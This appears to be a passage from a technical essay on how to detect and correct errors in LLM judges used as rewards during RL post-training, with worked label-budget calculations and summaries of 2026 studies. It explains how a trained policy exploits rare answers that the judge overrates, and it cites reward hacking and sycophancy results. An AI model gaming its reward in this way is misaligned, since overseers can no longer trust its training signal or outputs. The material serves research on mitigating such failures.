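Labels on current answers avoid these assumptions. The simplest use is to test whether the mean residual has moved away from zero. To detect a mean residual of size d at the 5% significance level with 80% power, a team needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / d)²

labels, where SD is the standard deviation of the residuals. In the running example, the base policy's residuals have an SD of 0.395. With 0.4, the formula becomes (1.12 / d)²:

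| Mean residual to detect | Labels per check | Labels for five checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31, as for the deliberately unhelpful policy | 13 | 65 |
| 0.10 | 125 | 625 |
| 0.05 | 502 | 2,510 |

Halving the error that the team wants to catch quadruples the number of labels needed, from 125 to 502. If the correction is fine, five checks have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing at the 1% level instead reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the 125 labels to 187 and the 502 to 747.

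An accurate judge takes fewer labels to check because its residuals vary less. The on-policy Brier score of Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge implies a residual SD of about 0.27, so detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 235 labels. They propose refitting on about 100 hard answers, which is roughly enough labels to detect the gap of 0.11 they found on hard answers.

One overall check may not be enough, because errors can cancel in the mean residual. Suppose the map overrates answers to the hardest quarter of prompts by 0.11 and underrates the rest by about 0.04, so the overall residual is zero. The team would have to test the hard prompts separately, which takes about 104 labels on those prompts.

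Refitting the map takes more labels than detecting that it has failed, especially once the judge accepts nearly everything. In Case B, a random sample of 125 answers would include about 106 that the judge accepted and 19 that it rejected. The new estimates would have margins of error of about ±0.10 for accepted answers and ±0.21 for rejected ones.

### Random answers or high-scoring ones

Labeling a random sample of answers can also miss errors that training will magnify. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers is bad in a way that the judge scores 0.5 higher than a good answer. A random sample of 125 would contain none of these answers 88% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies their probability relative to good answers by exp(0.5 / 0.05), or about 22,000, so their share rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Later checks would find them easily, but by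 then the policy would already have learned to produce them.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyzes a similar example and proposes envelope sampling. A team first trains a policy against the judge without correcting the judge's mistakes. It then samples answers from the trained policy, giving extra weight to the less probable ones, and asks experts to label them. Finally, it recalibrates the judge with these labels and trains the original policy against the recalibrated judge.

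They justify this with a bound on how much quality the final policy loses compared with training on the true reward. In the notation used here, it is

loss in quality ≤ coverage × variance of the remaining error / (2β)

Coverage is the largest ratio between how often the trained policy might write an answer and how often that answer appears among the candidates for labelling. If the labels come from the base policy, this ratio can be very large for rare answers with high scores. In the simplified example, the number of base-policy labels needed grows as the bad answers get rarer, while the number of envelope labels needed does not.

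Recalibrating on envelope samples reduced reward hacking on clinical notes and a sycophancy test, but recalibrating on base-policy samples did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is reasonably close to the judge's. The researchers acknowledge that a team usually cannot verify this. The method also requires training, or at least approximating, a policy that the team intends to discard.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead refreshed a judge during training. Their policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how small language models are trained. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, predicts how much each change will help, using records of past experiments in its prompt. Each reference label is the measured result of training the model, so labels take a lot of compute to collect.

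The judge started with 100 records. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers ran the current proposals that the judge rated highest and added the results to its prompt, for a total of 200 records. They compared this with two other ways of using 200 records:

| How the second 100 records were chosen | Average measured gain |
|---|---|
| Current proposals with the highest predicted gains | 17.06 |
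| Random experiments from the original collection, before training | 14.76 |
| Random current proposals | 10.84 |

The gains on tasks with ordinary left-to-right language models are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of prediction error. Fresh labels on randomly chosen answers did worse than the same number of old labels. Lin and colleagues suggest that random selection misses the answers that the judge overrates, or adds misleading records. In this experiment, which answers were labeled mattered more than whether the labels were recent.

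Labels for the highest-scoring answers cannot replace the random sample in the mean-residual test. The judge overrated many of these answers by chance, so their average residual exaggerates the overall error. A team can still use these labels to refit the calibration map, because choosing answers by score alone doesn't change the average label at each score.

### Whether the judge itself has to change

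Someone who doubts the value of recalibration might reply that the benefit comes from refreshing the judge, and that refitting a map from its scores would achieve little. The ranking results of Lin and colleagues support this. They measured how often the judge correctly ordered two proposals for the same task, and how closely its advantages pointed in the direction of the real ones (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none):

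| | Judge with its original 100 records | Judge with updated records |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly ordered pairs, step 16 to step 128 | 72%, falling to 37% | Between 61% and 69% |
| Agreement of advantages, step 16 to step 128 | 0.69, falling to −0.42 | Between 0.50 and 0.71 |

By the end, the fixed judge ordered pairs of proposals worse than chance, so its rewards pushed the policy toward the worse proposals. The two judges were scoring different policies by then, which could account for some of the difference. But when both judges scored the same proposals at step 96, the one with updated records ordered 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 46% for the one with the original records.

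Even a freshly fitted monotone map could not have repaired this order. Lin and colleagues describe another 2026 system, WMRL, which keeps the judge frozen and refits a monotone map to real experimental results at every training step. This is close to the recalibration that defenders of fresh corrections have in mind. Both systems predict the results of experiments, so they provide little evidence about how the approach would work with human ratings of summaries or advice.

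The reply goes too far, however, in treating the judge as the only thing worth updating. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep the judge and its rubric fixed and change how the scores on separate criteria are combined. For each group of answers, they estimate how saturated a criterion is: P is the average score on it as a share of the maximum, with more weight on the answers that earn high rewards. They then adjust the criterion's weight:

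new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − P)²

A small constant in the actual formula keeps weights above zero, and rescaling keeps their total unchanged. Suppose a prompt asks for a story in the first person, and the rubric gives fluency and the first-person requirement equal weight. If P is 0.95 for fluency and 0.50 for the requirement, their shares of the total weight become 1% and 99%. One answer scores 10 for fluency and 4 for the requirement, and another scores 7 and 6. The first answer wins 14 to 13 under equal weights, but the second wins under the new weights.

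With Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 48.62 on four general benchmarks, compared with about 46.15 for equal weights. Computing the weights at the start of training and never updating them gave 46.04, so the whole advantage depended on the updates. The trained policy also met 47.4% of the hard criteria, compared with 39.2% for equal weights, while its pass rate on easy criteria was nearly the same.

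Huang and colleagues improved training by reweighting criteria, with a frozen judge and no new labels. Unlike a refitted monotone map, their method and the refreshed judge of Lin and colleagues can both change which answer in a group gets the higher reward. But reweighting criteria does not restore calibration. If the judge wrongly marks a difficult criterion as unmet, the method gives that mistake more weight.

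A fairer test would compare two runs with the same policy and starting point, using the same labels to refit the calibration map in one and to update the judge in the other. With ordinary GRPO and a single accept-or-reject judge, refitting the map would not change the policy's training.

### What a changing reward costs

Refitting the map changes the reward scale, so the reward curve no longer tracks progress. With the policy unchanged, replacing the old map lowers the mean reward from 0.66 to 0.50 in Case B and raises it from 0.61 to 0.80 in Case A. A team that picks its best checkpoint by reward could therefore pick the one whose map inflates rewards the most. Storing the raw scores and applying the newest map to all of them puts the curve on one scale, but that map may be wrong for the earlier answers. A small set of labelled answers from each checkpoint gives a better comparison.

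Changing the reward during training also makes PPO's value function inaccurate. The value function is a network that predicts the reward an answer will get, and PPO uses it to compute advantages. When the reward changes, its predictions are wrong until it learns the new reward. Ackermann and Ishida reset the value function and the optimizer's running averages at every stage. They found that retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples worked much worse than every 100,000, probably because the value function was still inaccurate for the first 20,000 or so. More frequent recalibration can therefore make training worse even if each new reward is more accurate.

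GRPO avoids part of this problem because it has no value function and computes a new baseline for every group. The weights in *Focal Reward* can likewise change from one group to the next because all answers to a prompt are compared using the same weights. If a correction changed halfway through scoring a group, the answers in that group would no longer be scored by the same standard. Lin and colleagues kept the judge's records fixed between updates to those records, so each stretch of training had a single reward function.

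Refits also lag behind the policy, because labelling takes time and the policy keeps changing between refits. Suppose the map's error grows by 0.002 per step, a team refits every 50 steps, and labels arrive 20 steps after the policy wrote the answers. The map is then off by 0.04 just after a refit and by 0.14 just before the next one. Doubling the refit frequency would lower the error just before a refit to 0.09, but the error just after a refit would stay at 0.04 unless labelling were faster or training paused.

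Lin and colleagues' run shows the same pattern. At step 96, 32 steps after the third update, the judge with updated records overestimated the current proposals by 0.85 on the normalized reward scale, compared with about 2.0 for the judge with fixed records. After a fourth update with 36 more experiments, its overestimate fell to 0.17 by step 128.
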